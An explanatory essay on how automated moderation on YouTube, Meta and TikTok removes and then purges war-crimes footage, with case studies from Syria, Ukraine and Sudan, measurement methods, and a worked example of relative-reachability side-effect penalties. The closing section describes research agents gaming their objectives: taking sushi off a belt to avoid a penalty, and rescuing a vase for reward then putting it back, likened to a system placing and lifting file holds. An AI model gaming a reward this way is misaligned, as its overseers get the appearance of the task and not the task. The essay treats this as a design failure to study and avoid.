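# Designing automated systems to preserve what they remove

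## Removal, deletion and side effects: the basic ideas

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform shows and which it takes down. The largest platforms leave most of this work to software, which looks for violence, extremism, sexual material, spam and fraud, and usually acts within a day of upload. Some of the violent material is also a record of a crime. A phone video of the minutes after an air strike may break a platform's rule against graphic content, and so may a video of an execution that the killers filmed and posted. A prosecutor or historian may want either video years later, but by then the platform may have erased it.

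"Deleting" such a video can mean either removing it or destroying it. *Removal* takes it out of public view, whether or not a copy survives. *Destruction* erases the last recoverable copy. Moderation needs only removal, because once a beheading video is off the site, erasing the stored file protects no additional viewers there. Companies have other reasons to erase files, including storage costs, privacy law and material too harmful for anyone to keep. Erasure for those reasons should be decided separately, but in an ordinary moderation system, the decision to hide a post also starts the process that erases it.

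### One video's path through the system

Suppose a man in a besieged town films bodies in a street and uploads the clip. It will go through roughly the same steps on any large platform.

First, software computes the clip's hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents, and looks for it in a list of hashes of known banned files. An exact hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when somebody crops or recompresses the picture. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an assessment for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), lists hash matching among the older moderation tools, used mainly against child sexual abuse material and terrorist content (York and McSherry, 2026). A match involves no new judgment about the upload, because a person or an earlier program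 already judged the first copy. Since matching requires only the hash, the list can keep blocking new copies of a video long after the platform has erased the original, but nobody can rebuild the video from its hash.

New footage matches nothing, so it passes to a classifier, a model trained on large numbers of labelled examples. The classifier gives the clip a score for each rule, say 0.96 for graphic violence. The software automatically removes clips that score above an upper threshold set by the company, sends those in a middle band to a reviewer, and leaves the rest up. The reviewer used to be a person and may now be a large language model. YouTube says machine learning suits the task because it can find content similar to what the company has already removed, "even before it's viewed". This helps against spam, but it also means that once a platform has removed one month's footage from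 a war, it is more likely to remove the next month's.

Our clip scores high and disappears from the site. The uploader is normally told. YouTube emails the creator and offers an appeal, except where it removed the video on privacy grounds. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also allows appeals "unless there are extreme safety concerns", according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, and restores posts that it took down by mistake. Restoring a post requires a stored copy, so the clip still exists at this stage. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions on content and accounts in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, which gives people in the EU a right to challenge such decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026).

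A saved copy of removed content is useful for an appeal only while the user can still file one. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles such disputes under the EU law, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that it accepted cases about content removed in the previous six months. An appeal body also needs the file itself. In an earlier period, the centre overturned the platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that in some of those cases the platform had never sent the content, so the user won by default. These default rulings show that a review can go ahead without the content, but they don't prove that the content was destroyed, because a company can withhold a file it still has.

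The last step is the purge, when the platform erases the stored file and its backups expire, making the loss permanent. Every earlier step is removal, which somebody could still undo.

Purges can also remove material that broke no rule, because platforms act against whole accounts. When YouTube terminates a channel, it removes all the channel's videos, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*. Creator Handbook reports about 12 million terminations in 2025, most of them for spam, scams and the like. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, retells a *New York Times* report on Camille Hanson, whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged its accounts for fraud. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused, writing "All your information will be permanently deleted" and allowing no further review. Another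 user in the same article, Athenia Rodney, lost accounts after hackers seized them and could not recover them until the newspaper intervened. If the accounts did come back with their contents, the files had survived what the article calls deletion, and users cannot tell from the outside whether "deleted" files have been erased or kept.

When a platform purges a video, often the only people who could know are the uploader, if the notice arrived, and company staff, if there is a log entry. The Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals* reports that 38% of the videos YouTube removed in the third quarter of 2025 were taken down before anyone had watched them. On TikTok in the EU, automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the second half of 2025 with no human review, according to Global Dating Insights, a trade publication. The two figures come from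 different companies and should not be multiplied together, but they illustrate the worst case, a clip with no viewers and no human reviewer. Outside the company, only the uploader can say that such a clip existed, and in a war that person may be dead, fleeing or locked out of the account. Human Rights Watch concluded in a 2020 report, quoted by EFF, that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing unnoticed.

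### Side effects

Software can cause this kind of loss while working correctly. AI researchers call it a side effect, meaning a change the system causes that its task does not require and its objective does not take into account.

The usage goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sets out five ways a machine-learning system can cause accidents. Its example is a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but a real room also has walls, sockets and many other things a robot can damage, and nobody can list them all in advance. The researchers argue that an objective covering one aspect of the world "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment",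 so a system pursuing it may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task.

Moderation also has a goal and possible side effects. Meta's main measure is prevalence, an estimate of how often people's views land on content that breaks the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15–0.16%, down from 0.19–0.20%, and credit adjustments to the company's detection technology. Google's *Transparency Report* sorts removed YouTube videos by how many views they had before removal. TikTok's quarterly reports, as catalogued in *TikTok — Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, cover how much the company removed, how fast, how much of it before any user complained, and how much it put back. These are all sensible things to measure, but none of them counts permanent deletions. Hidden and destroyed videos both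 add nothing to prevalence, and destroying a video also saves storage costs.

The comparison with the robot is loose in one respect. Amodei and colleagues had in mind an agent that learns for itself how to earn a reward, whereas a classifier only produces scores, and the purge usually follows a retention rule that someone at the company wrote. The side effect therefore comes from the software, the rule and the scorecard together. This makes it easier to fix than the robot's, since a company can rewrite a retention rule without retraining anything.

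A moderation classifier can't be expected to learn to spare everything valuable. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, trace side effects to the models that autonomous systems work from, which always leave out part of the world. A moderation classifier's input is the frames, the sound, the caption and perhaps some facts about the account. None of this shows whether another copy of the video exists, or whether an investigator will be looking for footage of that street in five years. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that to avoid side effects, an agent has to understand the value of everything around it, including things its reward ignores. No moderation system will manage that for hundreds of millions of videos a quarter.

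In the 2016 paper's discussion of oversight, Amodei and colleagues make a more modest suggestion, that an office-cleaning robot should throw out obvious rubbish but set aside anything that could be somebody's property. It would then treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone. The robot does not need to know what the phone is worth, as long as its mistake can be undone. The paper adds that people could tell the robot's designers whether they had lost anything, though such checks might be rare. Appeals already provide this kind of check in moderation, but they fail in the cases described above, where the owner of the lost thing cannot answer.

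### Why better accuracy does not solve it

Automated moderation often removes content by mistake, and reducing those mistakes would preserve some evidence. Meta measures its "enforcement precision", the share of its takedowns that were correct under its own rules. Global Dating Insights reports that this was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, so up to one in ten Facebook takedowns and about one in eight Instagram takedowns were wrong. Meta prefers another figure, that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted. Since users post hundreds of billions of items a quarter on the two platforms, that could still mean up to hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. The errors also fall unevenly. According to the second part of EFF's assessment, documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that Meta's terrorism-detection algorithms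 wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77% of the time, and much war footage is in Arabic.

Even a classifier that made no errors would remove evidence. The execution video from the opening paragraph shows a killing, and a rule against graphic violence forbids it, so the classifier would remove it every time and the precision figure would go up. The video is also evidence, but no measure of how well a system applies the rules can reflect that. Better detection may even increase the amount of evidence removed. Meta reports that its newest AI systems find 10 percent more violations than human reviewers do. If the same fraction of violations is evidence as before, 10 percent more evidence leaves public view, and whatever the company later purges can't be recovered.

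A platform can make an exception for footage that documents abuses, which helps when its software can recognise such footage. But the same thirty-second clip may be a witness's record of a war crime or the perpetrator's boast, depending on who posted it and why. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a submission to Meta's Oversight Board from a group that works against online antisemitism, lists context as a key difficulty even for moderation with large language models. Its examples are hateful posts that look harmless, which suggests that misreading context can lead systems to keep harmful posts as well as remove legitimate ones. The exception also doesn't cover the perpetrator's boast, which should be taken off the site but may be the best evidence of all.

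Human review has the same limit. EFF wants human moderators to decide appeals, which is a good remedy for wrongful removals. But a careful moderator who reviews the execution video will apply the rule correctly and uphold the removal, and the file will still be due to be purged. Only a change in what happens after removal could save it.

### How far automation has gone

With fewer people in this path, somebody is less likely to recognise what a clip shows.

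In 2017 Facebook described its use of AI against extremist content as "fairly recent". A year later Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that, of the ISIS and al-Qaeda material the company removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. The pandemic then reduced the human workforce, and platforms relied more on software. EFF asked them at the time to treat this as temporary. In July 2026 York and McSherry called automation "the new norm", though they credited it with sparing poorly paid moderators some of the worst images people make.

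Between April and June 2026, TikTok removed about 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos that users published, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Automated systems detected 97.4% of the violations. TikTok removed 92.7% of the videos within a day and reinstated around 6.3 million after appeals. In the previous quarter, it removed 184 million and reinstated 8.8 million, IT-Online reports. The drop in reinstatements could mean fewer mistakes or fewer successful appeals, but the totals don't show which. Automated systems also flagged 11.89 million of the 12.14 million videos that YouTube removed in the third quarter of 2025. These detection figures don't show how many removals were decided automatically, since a person may still review what the software flags.

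Meta is now automating that second look as well. In March, its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever the new systems had consistently outperformed the old ones in testing. By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reported that Meta aimed to pass 90% for some formats by the end of the year.

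Accounts of how well this works conflict. Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November that "skeleton teams" were overseeing systems that miss nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly take down posts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports their complaints and Meta's reply that the new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans. One monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, logged 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com (2026), in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*. These numbers are small, and the group records only the takedowns it hears about, so part of the rise may be due to better reporting. Meta's 13 percent figure is an average, so moderation in languages such as Arabic or Tigrinya could have become worse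 even if the figure is correct.

The conflict is sharper over appeals. Meta said in March that people make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account. Constantin reports that the company said the same month that it would give AI more power over appeals, that it later laid off staff who handled them, and that an automated process rejected Hanson's appeal. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition for human review. Meta responds that its older tools, not the new ones, banned the accounts the *New York Times* had asked about, but this doesn't establish who or what rejected the appeals. The rejection of Hanson's appeal also served as notice of permanent deletion.

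## What automated removal has cost atrocity investigations

Most of the counted losses come from Syria. Few foreign journalists or investigators could work there after 2011, so Syrians filmed the war themselves and uploaded the footage, mainly to YouTube. The Benton Institute's *Erasing History* cites an estimate by Keith Hiatt of the technology nonprofit Benetech that the site held about 4 million videos related to Syria by 2017. A few small groups had been downloading copies, and they could later check their saved links against the live site to see how much was gone.

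### YouTube and Syria in 2017

In June 2017 Google announced that YouTube would use machine learning to detect extremist material. Kayyali and Althaibani's *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube*, written for the video-advocacy group WITNESS, dates the first reports of missing footage to July and describes a steep rise in August. Middle East Eye's *YouTube AI deletes war crime videos as 'extremist material'* reports that established organisations also lost material, including the outlet itself; Airwars, which tracks the toll of air strikes; and Bellingcat, which investigates conflicts using public footage.

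Hadi al-Khatib, co-founder of the Syrian Archive, reviewed around 900 groups and individuals and found that YouTube had shut some 180 Syria-related channels since June. The New Arab reported that the archive had worked with YouTube to restore about 20 of them, with some 400,000 videos, and that about 150,000 more videos were awaiting a decision. The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* reports that YouTube shut down 900 groups and individuals "almost overnight", and the Benton Institute also reports that 900 channels disappeared. Al-Khatib's figure of 180 is safer because he explained how he got it. The 900 figure may well come from the number of groups and individuals he reviewed.

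The 20 restored channels held about 20,000 videos each on average, so most of the missing footage had probably never been flagged. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, said in ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos* that "a few videos get wrongly flagged and a whole channel is deleted."

"Nothing is lost forever yet," al-Khatib said at the time, and he was right about many channels. But restoring a channel required a living owner and usually a contact at the company. Islamic State had executed the citizen journalist Al-Mutez Billah three years before YouTube's software took down his page, and AFP's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021) reports that nobody could get it restored. The Idlib Media Center recovered only some of its videos, after the Syrian Archive intervened. A manager at the Qasioun News Agency told The Intercept that YouTube had removed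 nearly 6,000 of the agency's videos since 2014 and restored only some of them. Al-Khatib also complained that restored accounts could disappear again a few days later.

The best-documented case of a probable total loss is older. In January 2014 a photographer named Abdulsalam reached a bakery in al-Bab, near Aleppo, just after a barrel bomb had hit it. He uploaded his pictures to Facebook within hours, partly because he feared for his camera and computer. Seven months later Facebook emailed him to say that it had removed them as too gory, following complaints from users. By then Islamic State had stormed the town and his hard drive had burned with his office, so he had no copy left, though Facebook may still have had the files. Human Rights Watch had been documenting a pattern of helicopter attacks on bakeries around Aleppo, and its researcher Ole Solvang told The Intercept that such pictures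 could become important evidence at a trial.

### Counting dead links

The Syrian Archive then began counting missing posts each month. It picks out accounts that post human rights material, downloads their posts to its own servers, and runs a script that checks whether every original link still works. Asher-Schapiro and Barkawi reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation in June 2020 that the archive had found more than 350,000 YouTube videos missing that May, up from 200,000 a year earlier. Jeff Deutch, a researcher at the archive, said that the rate of takedowns had roughly doubled since the start of the year, from 13% to 20%.

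The figures of 13% and 20% fit the share of the whole collection that was offline. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*, the 2020 report that EFF quotes, lists 361,061 of the archive's 1,748,358 videos, or 21%, as missing in June of that year. The figures sound like monthly rates but can't be, because losing a fifth of the links every month would remove two-thirds of them in five months. If the collection was about the same size in January, the rise from 13% to 20% means that about 120,000 videos disappeared in about five months, or between 1.6% and 1.7% of the surviving ones each month.

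That is still a sharp acceleration. Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, in a 2019 paper for EFF, the Syrian Archive and WITNESS, counted 206,077 missing videos by May 2019. By the same arithmetic, the total grew by only about 20,000 over the rest of that year. In March 2020 YouTube announced that its software would start removing some content without human review because of the pandemic. The timing suggests that human reviewers had been saving a lot of footage, though the totals can't prove it. According to AFP, almost a quarter of the collection was offline by March 2021.

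The 2019 paper also identifies 381 missing videos that documented air strikes on hospitals and other medical facilities. One of the missing videos, from Tafas in 2012, showed government forces shelling staff and patients inside the national hospital.

Human Rights Watch reports published between 2007 and February 2020 linked to at least 5,396 posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to support allegations of abuse. When the organization's staff revisited the links in April 2020, they found that 619 no longer worked. The sample is small, but a researcher had already judged every post in it worth citing. The table shows this audit alongside the counts by the Syrian Archive and its sister project for Yemen, all as Human Rights Watch reports them.

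| Collection | Date | Items checked | No longer online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian Archive, YouTube | June 2020 | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Syrian Archive, Twitter | June 2020 | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube | June 2020 | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, Twitter | June 2020 | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |
| Human Rights Watch citations | April 2020 | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |

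The first four rows count only items that the two archives have saved, so that material was removed but not destroyed. The Human Rights Watch row may be worse, because the organisation did not begin building a comprehensive archive until after this audit. In May 2020 it sent the dead links to the three companies and asked for access so that it could archive the material. Human Rights Watch says they did not grant the request. Twitter replied that a US law, the Stored Communications Act, barred it from handing over users' content without a warrant. Facebook sent a brief email that left most of the questions unanswered, and Google had not replied by the time of publication.

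Even when copies turn up elsewhere, finding them takes time. Lawyers working on the case of Flight MH17, the airliner shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, asked Bellingcat for the results of its investigation, and Higgins found that much of the material it had relied on had gone offline. His team spent significant time tracking down substitutes. A European police officer who investigates war crimes told Human Rights Watch that missing content had become "a daily part of my work experience".

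### Test uploads from Ukraine

It is rarely possible to tell from a dead link why the content is gone. In 2023 the BBC avoided this problem by uploading footage itself. Ihor Zakharenko, a Ukrainian journalist, had filmed the bodies of 17 people killed by Russian forces in a suburb of Kyiv. International Media Support (2025), a media-development organisation, says that Facebook, Instagram and YouTube automatically deleted his videos soon after he posted them. The BBC posted four of them on Instagram and YouTube from dummy accounts. Instagram took down three within a minute and YouTube removed them within ten, according to The New Arab's *Tech companies' use of AI risks erasing evidence of potential war crimes* (2023). The student magazine Pi Media reports that the BBC appealed on the ground that the videos were evidence of war crimes, and that the platforms rejected the appeals.

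Four clips are too few to estimate a removal rate, and platforms may treat a new account more harshly than a known journalist's. But the test rules out deletion by the owner, and it detects removals that link checks miss, where a video disappears before anyone could have saved it.

### Three channels closed under sanctions

Some mass removals start with a government decision rather than a classifier. In September 2025 the US State Department imposed sanctions on three Palestinian human rights groups, Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, over their work with the International Criminal Court (ICC). In early October YouTube deleted their channels. The Intercept (2025) counted more than 700 lost videos, including an analysis of the killing of the journalist Shireen Abu Akleh and testimony from Palestinians who said Israeli forces had tortured them. YouTube confirmed that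 it had acted because of the sanctions, although it had told Al-Haq that the reason was content that "violates our guidelines".

Some of the videos survive on the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, Facebook or Vimeo. The groups made many of them and may have the originals. But nobody has an index of what was on the channels, and The Intercept found that many videos seem to be unavailable anywhere else online. A better classifier would not have helped, because YouTube did not have to find anything wrong with any of the videos to remove them. A rule that closing a channel does not erase its files would have covered both this case and the Syrian ones.

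### Sudan in 2026

No count comparable to the Syrian one seems to be public for the wars of 2026, but the material at risk exists. *Written Testimony* (Raymond, 2026), given to a committee of the British parliament, describes how soldiers of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese paramilitary group, filmed their own killings and posted the videos when they took the city of El Fasher in October 2025. The UN's human rights office concluded that at least 6,000 people died in the first six days.

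Bellingcat traced TikTok videos from the same war that showed a boy, apparently in his early teens, celebrating with the RSF after it captured an army base. According to Dabanga's *Sudan's 'lion cubs'*, TikTok took down his account after Bellingcat asked about it, by which time one of his videos had more than 1.6 million views. TikTok had good reason to stop showing videos of a child soldier, but they are also evidence that someone put him among the fighters. Bellingcat had presumably saved what it needed. It isn't public whether TikTok kept the rest of the account, so the removal isn't a proven loss of evidence.

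### What surviving videos can do

In August 2017, as YouTube's new software was clearing out Syrian channels, the ICC issued a warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. It accused him of murder as a war crime for killing or ordering the killing of 33 people in seven incidents around Benghazi. This was the ICC's first warrant based mainly on evidence from social media. In July 2018 the court issued a second warrant over a further incident. According to Human Rights Watch, the warrants relied on seven videos of the killings, some of which al-Werfalli's own unit had posted. Asher-Schapiro and Barkawi describe another video, which purportedly shows him shooting ten blindfolded prisoners.

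A rule against graphic violence would cover all of these videos, and a good classifier would find them quickly. The court had them because its investigators were following events in Libya as they happened and could save what they saw. The court usually starts investigating years after the crimes, by which time a platform may have deleted the footage. Julian Nicholls, one of the prosecutors on the case, told The Intercept that the thought of a usable video disappearing before anyone identified it kept him awake at night.

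A warrant is still only an accusation. Gunmen killed al-Werfalli in Benghazi in March 2021, so no court ever tested the videos at trial.

A Swedish court did convict Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a Syrian rebel, and sentenced him to life in prison for taking part in the execution of captured soldiers. A 2013 *New York Times* video showed him taking part, but he argued that the men had first had a lengthy trial. The prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, found YouTube videos of Sakhanh in the battle that preceded the killings and subpoenaed YouTube for the upload times. Facebook supplied time-stamped posts from the rebel group's deleted account. Together, the videos and posts showed that at most 48 hours passed between the attack and the executions, too little for the trial Sakhanh described. Attorps could establish this timeline because Facebook still held the deleted account's data and he, as a national prosecutor,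 could compel the company to produce it.

### What the counts miss

A link check can't distinguish posts removed by a platform from posts deleted by their owners. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that uploaders may have deleted some of its 619 items or made them private. Individuals and armies both have obvious reasons to do this in a war. In September 2015 the US-led coalition against Islamic State posted a video of what it called a strike on a car-bomb factory near Mosul. Bassim Razzo, an Iraqi, recognised his own house and his brother's. The strike had killed four members of his family. The coalition took the video down in November 2016, after the journalist Azmat Khan asked about it, and within weeks began removing all its strike videos from YouTube. Khan and a colleague had kept a copy. A monthly link check would log this video the same way as one removed by a classifier, although the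 coalition was hiding evidence against itself.

Copies may also survive where nobody has looked. Nick Waters of Bellingcat found an unusually clear video of a 2015 air strike in Yemen that had been on YouTube for years, but it was gone when he returned the next day. He learned only in 2020 that the Yemeni Archive had it. A pharmacist from Aleppo known as Imad needed to prove for an asylum claim that a barrel bomb had hit his shop, but every video of the attack had disappeared from YouTube. The New Arab reports that Mnemonic, the parent organisation of the Syrian and Yemeni archives, had saved one. If either man had stopped looking earlier, his video would have been recorded as destroyed.

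The watched links are also not a random sample. The Syrian Archive chooses accounts because they document abuses, and such accounts probably attract more removals than a typical Syrian user's. But a video enters the collection only if it stays up long enough for someone to find and download it, which leaves out the quickest removals. Groups that work with the archive also have a better chance of getting their material back. These biases push in different directions, so the 21% is not a reliable estimate for all 4 million Syrian videos.

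The largest gap is the material that platforms remove before anyone sees it. This made up 94.2% of TikTok's removals in one three-month period of 2021, according to the BBC's *Are tech companies removing evidence of war crimes?* (2022), though most of it was surely spam and the like. One police officer interviewed by Human Rights Watch said that somebody nearly always mentions a post that people have seen, which tells him what to request from the company. When software blocks a video at upload, nobody has seen it to mention it, so he doesn't know to request it.

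### Telling moderation from voluntary deletion

The timing of deletions can help distinguish posts that a platform removed from those their owners deleted. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) covers about 2 million Facebook posts that 2,551 US news pages published around the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. The researchers had collected the posts for an earlier study, using a program that revisited recent ones every day. When they checked again in September 2021, 10,811 posts were gone. Facebook gave no reasons, so the researchers estimated how long each of these posts had lasted, from its publication to the last day the program found it.

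In normal weeks, about 90% of the removed posts were last seen within 30 hours of publication. The removal rate then fell sharply, and the rest disappeared over a much longer period. The drop came at the same time after publication across many unrelated pages. One company's review process could produce that pattern, but hundreds of page owners independently deciding to delete their posts would be unlikely to.

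For comparison, the researchers used 185 deletions that were certainly voluntary, all by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which confirmed that it takes down its posts about missing children once the children are found. These posts had lasted a median of 2.4 days, compared with 0.9 days for removed posts in general. On January 11, Facebook announced that it would remove "Stop the Steal" content. In the four days from January 12, the number of individual posts disappearing rose to 575 a day, from 183 in the normal weeks, and nearly half were more than 30 hours old, compared with about 7% before. The announced policy change explains this much better than many owners suddenly deciding to delete their own posts.

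Goldstein and colleagues conclude that most of the removals were moderation, which the evidence supports, but their method works only on groups of posts and can't show why any single post disappeared. Daily checks also miss many posts that last less than a day. The method would be even harder to apply to war footage. Activists who hear that soldiers are searching phones might all delete their posts on the same night, which would look like a burst of moderation. The Facebook study also excluded pages that had disappeared entirely, because all of a page's posts then share one deletion time regardless of their age, and in Syria whole channels were a large part of the loss. The platform's removal notice is better evidence for those channels, if the owner is alive and willing to share it.

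### The platforms' replies

The companies have never defended the removal of war-crimes footage as such. Middle East Eye's *YouTube admits 'wrong call' over deletion of Syrian war crime videos* reports that YouTube apologised to the Syrian groups in August 2017 and said that with so many videos "sometimes we make the wrong call". Juniper Downs, then its director of public policy, noted that the same clip can be news or glorification, and said that YouTube was working on teaching people who document violence to add context. This is fair, but it doesn't help when the person who uploaded a video has already died, or when the uploader is a perpetrator who won't follow the advice.

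Google and Meta also point to exemptions for graphic material in the public interest. In the BBC's test, the exemption didn't protect the material at upload or on appeal, so a platform can have such a rule without its software or reviewers applying it.

Reinstatement has a better record. Mnemonic has helped to restore 650,357 items, and YouTube has brought back at least one piece of content two years after taking it down. But reinstatement depends heavily on who asks. Baraa Razzouk, a student journalist in Idlib, had not appealed the removal of his videos, but YouTube restored 17 of them after the Thomson Reuters Foundation contacted the company.

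Facebook removed 25.5 million items for graphic violence in the first quarter of 2020, according to company figures that Human Rights Watch collected. Users appealed fewer than 2% of those removals, and a quarter of the appeals succeeded. In the category of terrorist propaganda, Facebook restored 22,900 items on appeal and another 199,200 without an appeal. Appeals therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the mistakes that Facebook corrected in the category that matters most for war footage.

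When outsiders ask for removed files, the companies cite the law or the uploader's wishes. YouTube told Christoph Koettl of Amnesty International that it could not restore a video said to show an unlawful killing in Nigeria, and told The Intercept that in such cases it must respect the original poster's decision. Facebook wrote to Human Rights Watch that legal limits on data retention require it to delete removed content from its servers after a period that depends on the type of abuse. Koettl called the platforms "privately owned evidence lockers" and said they had never meant to take on that role. By 2022 Meta was telling the BBC that it was "exploring ways to preserve" removed content from Ukraine. TikTok sent its general policies, while Google and Twitter did not answer. Human Rights Watch wants an independent archive to preserve removed content instead.

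### How to measure the losses

A watchdog group can do most of what follows with a modest server and some patience, but it needs the platform's operator for the last step.

1. Choose the posts by a fixed rule before any of them disappear, for instance every fiftieth public post that names a town under attack. Trusted accounts are worth following too, but in a separate group, because only the random group supports an estimate for all the posts that a search can find.

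2. Save the video, the page and the posting time immediately, then keep checking the link. Goldstein and colleagues suggest hourly checks during the day for posts up to three days old and nightly checks for the rest. Their own data lacked the images and videos, so they could not examine what the removed posts had shown.

3. Note the exact error message and try again over several days, so that an outage doesn't count as a removal. Record whether one post went or the whole account.

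4. Work out the causes as far as possible. Ask the uploader where that is safe. Compare the timing with a set of known voluntary deletions and with the dates of new rules or new software. Some cases will stay unexplained, and the published figures should include them as such.

5. Look for other copies, and publish separate totals for posts out of public view, posts with no known copy outside the platform, and posts that the platform confirms it has erased. Only the last are certain cases of destruction. For a monthly rate, divide the links that died during the month by the links that were alive when it began. This avoids the confusion over the Syrian Archive's 13% and 20%.

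6. Upload test footage, with the permission of the person who filmed it, to estimate how much disappears before anyone sees it. The BBC's design would be more informative with dozens of clips, accounts of different ages, and some harmless videos from the same places for comparison.

7. An operator can measure what outsiders can't, because it has the removed files until it purges them. It should draw a random sample from the files due for purging and give it to reviewers who know the language and the conflict. Suppose a platform is about to purge a million videos, and reviewers find possible evidence of a serious crime in 30 out of a sample of 2,000. That is 1.5%, or about 15,000 videos, with a margin of error that runs from roughly 10,000 to 20,000. The files in the sample need a hold, an instruction that suspends their destruction, until the review is over.

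## Measuring how much an irreversible action takes away

Counting dead links measures losses that have already happened. To avoid causing losses, a system needs to estimate what an action will take away before it acts. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Around 2018, researchers in this field began working seriously on how to make such estimates, mostly using examples like broken vases rather than deleted videos.

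An obvious measure is whether the agent can still get back to where it started, but this works only if the task requires no permanent change. An agent told to make an omelette has to break eggs, and the first broken egg already brings the maximum penalty because it can't be undone. Breaking every vase in the kitchen as well adds nothing to the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure that keeps rising with the damage.

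### Relative reachability

For every state the world could be in, the measure compares how hard that state is to reach now with how hard it would otherwise have been.

The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is γ^N. N is the number of steps on the quickest route from x to y, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, a number no greater than 1. If γ is 0.9, a state one step away scores 0.9 and a state two steps away 0.81. The state the agent is already in scores 1, and a state with no route to it scores 0. Where chance affects the route, R is the average of γ^N under the best available plan. The penalty is then:

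d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the state after the agent's action, b is the baseline state it is compared with, S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states in S. The sum runs over every state x in S. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents states that have become easier to reach from cancelling out those that have become harder to reach. The agent's total reward is r − βd, where r is the reward for the task and β is the weight the designer gives the penalty d. A large enough task reward can therefore still justify an irreversible action.

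For example, a clip can be visible, hidden or destroyed. The platform can hide a visible clip, restore a hidden one, or destroy either in one step, but it can't recover a destroyed clip. Each step discounts reachability by a factor of 0.9, and the baseline is the visible clip.

| State of the clip | Reachability of "visible" | Reachability of "hidden" | Reachability of "destroyed" |
|---|---|---|---|
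| Visible (baseline) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hidden | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Destroyed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hiding the clip only makes the "visible" state slightly harder to reach, so it scores (0.1 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.033. Destroying the clip makes both other states unreachable, so it scores (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.633, which is nineteen times as high.

Suppose getting the clip off the site is worth 1 to the platform, whether it hides or erases the file, and erasing saves a further 0.01 in storage. Without a penalty, erasing scores 1.01 and hiding scores 1, the kind of tiny advantage that Amodei and colleagues warned about. With the penalty, hiding scores 1 − 0.033β and erasing scores 1.01 − 0.633β. Hiding scores higher than erasing once β passes about 0.017, and higher than leaving the clip up until β reaches about 30. The designer can therefore be wrong about β by a factor of several hundred and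 the system will still hide the clip.

Setting γ to 1, which Krakovna and colleagues call undiscounted reachability, removes the upper limit. Hiding the clip then scores exactly 0, because it can still be restored, and destroying it scores two-thirds.

### What to compare with

A badly chosen baseline can reward an agent for doing harm. One natural choice is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state took the dish off the belt. The researchers call this interference. Similarly, a moderation system penalised for any departure from yesterday's state of the site would do better by blocking users from deleting their own posts.

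The inaction baseline avoids this by using the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and some versions of the penalty continue for as long as it stays intact. The best strategy is then to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a system rewarded for placing holds on files due for purging might place each hold and then lift it. Undiscounted relative reachability doesn't have this problem, because moving the vase is reversible and so incurs no penalty.

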